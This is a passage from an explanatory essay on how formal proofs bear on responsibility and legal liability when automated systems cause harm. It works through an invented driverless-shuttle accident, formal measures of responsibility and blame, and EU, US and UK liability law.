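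Some responsibility gaps are real, in that nobody is to blame for the accident. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society usually spreads the cost of such blameless accidents through insurance and taxes, so people who are hurt can still get compensation.

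### Counting a proof as evidence of care

On the modest view, a proof is one piece of evidence about how careful the makers were, and its value depends on what they proved. A proof that the pump never exceeds 10 is good evidence that they programmed it carefully, but no evidence that they chose that limit carefully.

A proof is also evidence about the accident itself, so the word "only" in this view is slightly too strong. If a theorem covers the pump's rate calculation and the theorem's assumptions held on the day, an error in that calculation did not cause the overdose, however careless the makers were in general.

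Proving something also changes what the makers know, which can make them more blameworthy. If they wrote "all patients are adults" in their list of assumptions and then sold the pump to a children's hospital, they cannot plead ignorance. A company that didn't write such lists, in order to avoid blame, would be ignorant through its own fault, like John, who threw away the treadmill's instructions.

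### Locating the fault

Investigators can start by comparing the accident with the theorem. If the theorem's conclusion turned out to be false, then an assumption failed, a tool was faulty, or the program in the machine was not the one in the proof. If the conclusion was true and somebody was hurt anyway, then the property was too weak to prevent the harm, or the cause lay in something the proof did not cover. In practice there are five places to look:

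| Where the fault lies | Example | Whose decisions to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | The motor's unverified program runs it too fast | Those who tested that program and decided not to verify it |
| Property | The limit is too high for a child | Those who chose and approved the limit |
| Assumption | A new drug dissolves the pump's tubing | Those who were supposed to keep the assumption under review |
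| Tool | The proof checker accepts a false step | Those who chose the checker and decided against using a second one |
| Use beyond the stated limits | A children's ward uses a pump labelled for adults only | Those who sent it there, and those who wrote the label |

For each fault, the investigators then ask who controlled the choice that led to it, and what that person knew or should have known. That person may not be the one who did the work. If an engineer asked for a second checker and a manager refused, for example, the manager controlled that choice.

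They should go through all five places even after finding a fault, because accidents often have several causes and the most visible one is usually closest to the scene. Who investigates also matters. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires a forum, meaning people entitled to demand an explanation, question it and perhaps impose a penalty. A maker that investigates its own proof and reports to nobody does not meet this requirement.

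### A shuttle on wet leaves

In an invented accident, a bus company runs driverless shuttles through a town at 10 metres a second, with an attendant on board who can press a stop button. The shuttles' maker has proved that they always stop before reaching any stationary object that the sensors report from at least 13 metres away. The proof assumes that the brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 metres a second squared:

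```
before the brakes act (0.3 seconds):   10 × 0.3       =  3 m
braking at 5 m/s²:                     10² / (2 × 5)  = 10 m
total                                                 = 13 m
```

One wet October morning, a fallen cyclist is lying in the road just past a bend. The shuttle's sensors report him from 14 metres away, and the brakes act 0.3 seconds later, with 11 metres to go. But the road is covered in leaves and the tyres are worn, so the shuttle slows at only 3 metres per second squared. It is still moving at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 11), or about 5.8 metres per second, when it hits him and breaks both his legs.

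That afternoon the bus company announces that the software was formally verified and worked correctly, and that it has suspended the attendant. Independent investigators then go through the five places:

| Where they look | What they find |
|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | No fault; the sensors reported the cyclist, and the brakes acted on time |
| Property | No fault; if it had held, the shuttle would have stopped |
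| Tool | No fault; a second checker accepts the proof, and the shuttle had the right program |
| Assumption | The maker had tested the brakes on dry and wet asphalt, but never on leaves |
| Use beyond the stated limits | The manual required 3 millimetres of tread, and the tyres had 1.5 |

The attendant did nothing wrong. The collision came 1.7 seconds after the sensors reported the cyclist, and the button works the same brakes that the program had already applied. Pressing it could have made a difference only within the first 0.3 seconds, which is faster than people react.

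The engineer who wrote the proof put the braking figure at the top of the list of assumptions, sent it to the maker's head of safety and asked for tests on other surfaces, so the engineer is not to blame either. The head of safety never ordered the tests. The shuttles send their braking data to the maker every night, and in the previous autumn they had recorded eleven stops on leafy roads in which they decelerated at less than 5 metres per second squared. An analyst reported this, but the head of safety did nothing. The head of safety is to blame because they controlled the choice, knew of the danger and could have lowered the shuttles' speed.

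So is the bus company's depot manager. A mechanic had reported the worn tyres two weeks earlier, and the manager put off replacing them to save money.

If the analyst had never looked at the data, the head of safety would have a slightly better excuse, but not a good one. Drivers have always known that wet leaves are slippery, and somebody whose proof depends on the brakes ought to ask about the leaves.

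### Calculating shares of responsibility

Either fault alone would have caused a collision. With good tyres on leaves, or worn tyres on clean wet asphalt, the shuttle would have slowed at 4 metres per second squared and hit the cyclist at about 3.5 metres per second. The depot manager can therefore object that new tyres would not have prevented the collision, and the head of safety can object that clearing the leaves would not have prevented it either.

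Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, have an answer to such objections. They ask how many other things would have to change before a given factor became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is:

```
1 / (k + 1)
```

If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted the other way, a given voter's vote would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure agrees, at least roughly, with how people allocate responsibility.

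In the shuttle case, one other thing would have to change before either fault became decisive, so each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and neither objection reduces that to zero.

Baier and colleagues' method for the railway switches, in which people join a team one at a time, can also assign responsibility after an accident. It checks whether the team could have prevented the harm by acting differently while everyone outside it did what they actually did. Baier and colleagues point out that the result depends on what one assumes about situations that never arose. If one assumes that the people outside the team would have helped in those situations, everyone who bears any responsibility bears an equal share.

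To apply this to the shuttle, suppose that the head of safety could only have had the leaves cleared, and the depot manager could only have replaced the tyres. The two could then have prevented the collision only together, so whoever joins the team last makes the difference and each again gets 1/2. The two methods can disagree, however, if the shuttle would have stopped in time with just one of the faults absent:

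| | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Share by the team method |
|---|---|---|
| Either fault alone would cause the collision | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Only both faults together would cause it | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The shares in the team method always add up to 1, so adding another culprit can reduce everyone else's share. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1.

The result also depends on which options the model includes. The head of safety could also have limited the shuttles to 7 metres a second. Even on leaves and with worn tyres, the shuttle would then have stopped after about 10 metres, well short of the cyclist. If the model includes that option, the head of safety could have prevented the collision without anyone else, so the team method assigns the whole share to the head of safety and none to the depot manager.

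*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a simpler example in which two voters back the winner, one with 1,000 votes and the other with one. If the first voter may split the 1,000 votes evenly between the candidates, that one change could make the single vote decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the first voter must cast them all together, the single vote can never matter, and its degree is 0. Whoever decides which changes are possible therefore strongly influences the answer.

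None of these numbers measures blame, because the head of safety would be just as blameworthy for ignoring eleven warnings whether or not the tyres were worn. To account for what a person knows, Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected an action to have, averaged over the situations the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may want to use what a person should have known rather than what the person believed. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a high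 one if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked.

The degree of blame comes closer to moral blame but is still different from it. Suppose the depot manager thought there was a one in fifty chance that the worn tyres would decide whether the shuttle hit somebody. The manager's degree of blame is then 0.02. Now suppose a patient will certainly die without an operation that has a one in five chance of killing them. If the surgeon operates and the patient dies earlier as a result, the surgeon's degree of blame is 0.2. Yet the surgeon did the right thing, while the manager risked people's lives to save the price of a set of tyres. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgements must also consider people's intentions and alternatives, which their definitions leave out. They hope only that the definitions will help to clarify such judgements.

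### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Companies that build a system together can decide in advance how to settle disputes. In 2011 the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer and colleagues, working with lawyers, proposed that contracts define in formal terms which party is liable for each kind of failure and what records would show that it had occurred. Their case study was a system for signing documents on a mobile phone. A customer might deny having signed, or complain that the screen had shown a different document from the one signed. The parties would agree beforehand which patterns in the system's logs would make each of them liable, and a program could then search the logs for those patterns.

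The formal specification here describes what counts as each party's failure, as well as what the system should do. For instance, the shuttle's maker and the bus company could have agreed that the maker would pay if the shuttle braked at less than 5 metres per second squared with at least 3 millimetres of tread on its tyres, and that the bus company would pay if there was less tread. That would have settled this dispute quickly. The tyres had too little tread, so the bus company would have paid the whole bill, even though the maker's head of safety had ignored eleven warnings. To share the cost when both were at fault, the companies would have had to write that into the contract.

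*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes related research on programs that run at the same time and interact. The research uses the programs' logs to try to identify the actions that caused a security violation, with legal accountability in mind.

Logs can be incomplete, and the company that keeps them may have a reason to alter them, so the parties should store copies with someone independent. Such a contract can divide the damages only between the companies that signed it. The cyclist never agreed to its definitions, so the contract should not limit what he can claim.

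### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability law gives him that protection in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Member states have to write the directive into their own laws, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

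Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, so evidence of care is not in itself a defence. If a shuttle sold under these rules injures a cyclist on wet leaves, the court will consider the shuttle's foreseeable uses, which include driving on leaves because towns have them on their roads every autumn. A proof that the shuttle stops on asphalt would not show that it is safe for that use.

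If the cyclist shows that the claim is plausible, a court can require the maker to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. A million lines of proof would be unlikely to qualify, but the evidence could include the list of assumptions and the eleven weak stops. If the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence, the court would presume that the shuttle was defective. The court must also presume that the shuttle was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the cyclist shows that this is likely but the complexity of the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker may rebut these presumptions, and a proof could help. If the cyclist claimed that a programming error had delayed the brakes, the maker could use the theorem and the logs to show that it had not.

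Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. A proof attempt that failed to reveal a defect would be some evidence that it was hard to find. But a manufacturer that never attempted a proof will probably struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered an ordinary programming error, now that AI systems find such errors while writing proofs. Member states may withhold this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so. The defence would fail in the shuttle's case anyway, because the problem of wet leaves is well known.

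The law comes closest to passing responsibility to the specification's authors when it deals with suppliers. Suppose another company wrote the shuttle's braking program, and the maker had instructed it to assume 5 metres per second squared. The supplier is not liable if it can prove that the shuttle's defect resulted from those instructions, and a proof that the program followed them exactly would greatly help its case. The maker would still be liable to the cyclist.

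Several other rules in the European Union's Directive limit what a proof or a contract can achieve:

- The maker's liability does not shrink because somebody else, such as the depot manager, also contributed. The maker can only try to recover part of the money from the bus company under national law. The cyclist's own fault may reduce the amount.
- A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot do this if the cause was software under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A proof about the version it originally sold is therefore not enough if it could have sent an update that lowered the shuttles' speed.
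- No contract can limit liability to the injured person. This removes much of the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, at least for the kinds of damage the Directive covers.
- Free and open-source software that people develop outside commercial activity is exempt. Volunteers who wrote a library are not liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the library into a shuttle is liable for the shuttle.

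### Care as a defence in the United States

American law gives more weight to whether a company took care. Turner and Richardson (1999), both computer scientists, explain that the law distinguishes design defects from manufacturing defects. The standard for design defects is based on negligence, so a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A company is liable for manufacturing defects however careful it was. At the time, no court had applied strict product liability to software.

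If Floridi and colleagues are right that software malfunctions are nearly always design errors, a proof could often help an American defendant. The shuttle's makers could use one to show that they had been careful about the program, though the eleven ignored stops would badly weaken their claim to have been careful about the brakes. A proof would help much less if somebody had installed a corrupted copy of the program in one shuttle. That looks more like a manufacturing defect, and the proof would not cover the program that was running when the shuttle hit the cyclist.

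### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem of the person behind the wheel. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test for authorisation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

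While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. That person must still take over if the vehicle signals for it with enough notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. This immunity keeps many people out of the crumple zone. It would not have protected the safety driver in Arizona, because a test car that its driver is supposed to supervise is not an authorised vehicle driving itself. If nobody on board a service is ready to drive, a licensed operator has its own duties, so a British shuttle company could not leave everything to the attendant.

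The main law on compensation is an earlier one, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The insurer, not the cyclist, would have to understand the proof and find the fault, and it can afford to hire people who can read the theorem and its assumptions.

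A proof could support an application for authorisation but would not be enough, because the test concerns how the vehicle drives on real roads. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for a self-driving company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information they have required, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Even if the shuttle's maker sent a correct proof and stated the braking assumption clearly, it could still face prosecution if the authorities had also required its braking records and it left out the eleven weak stops.
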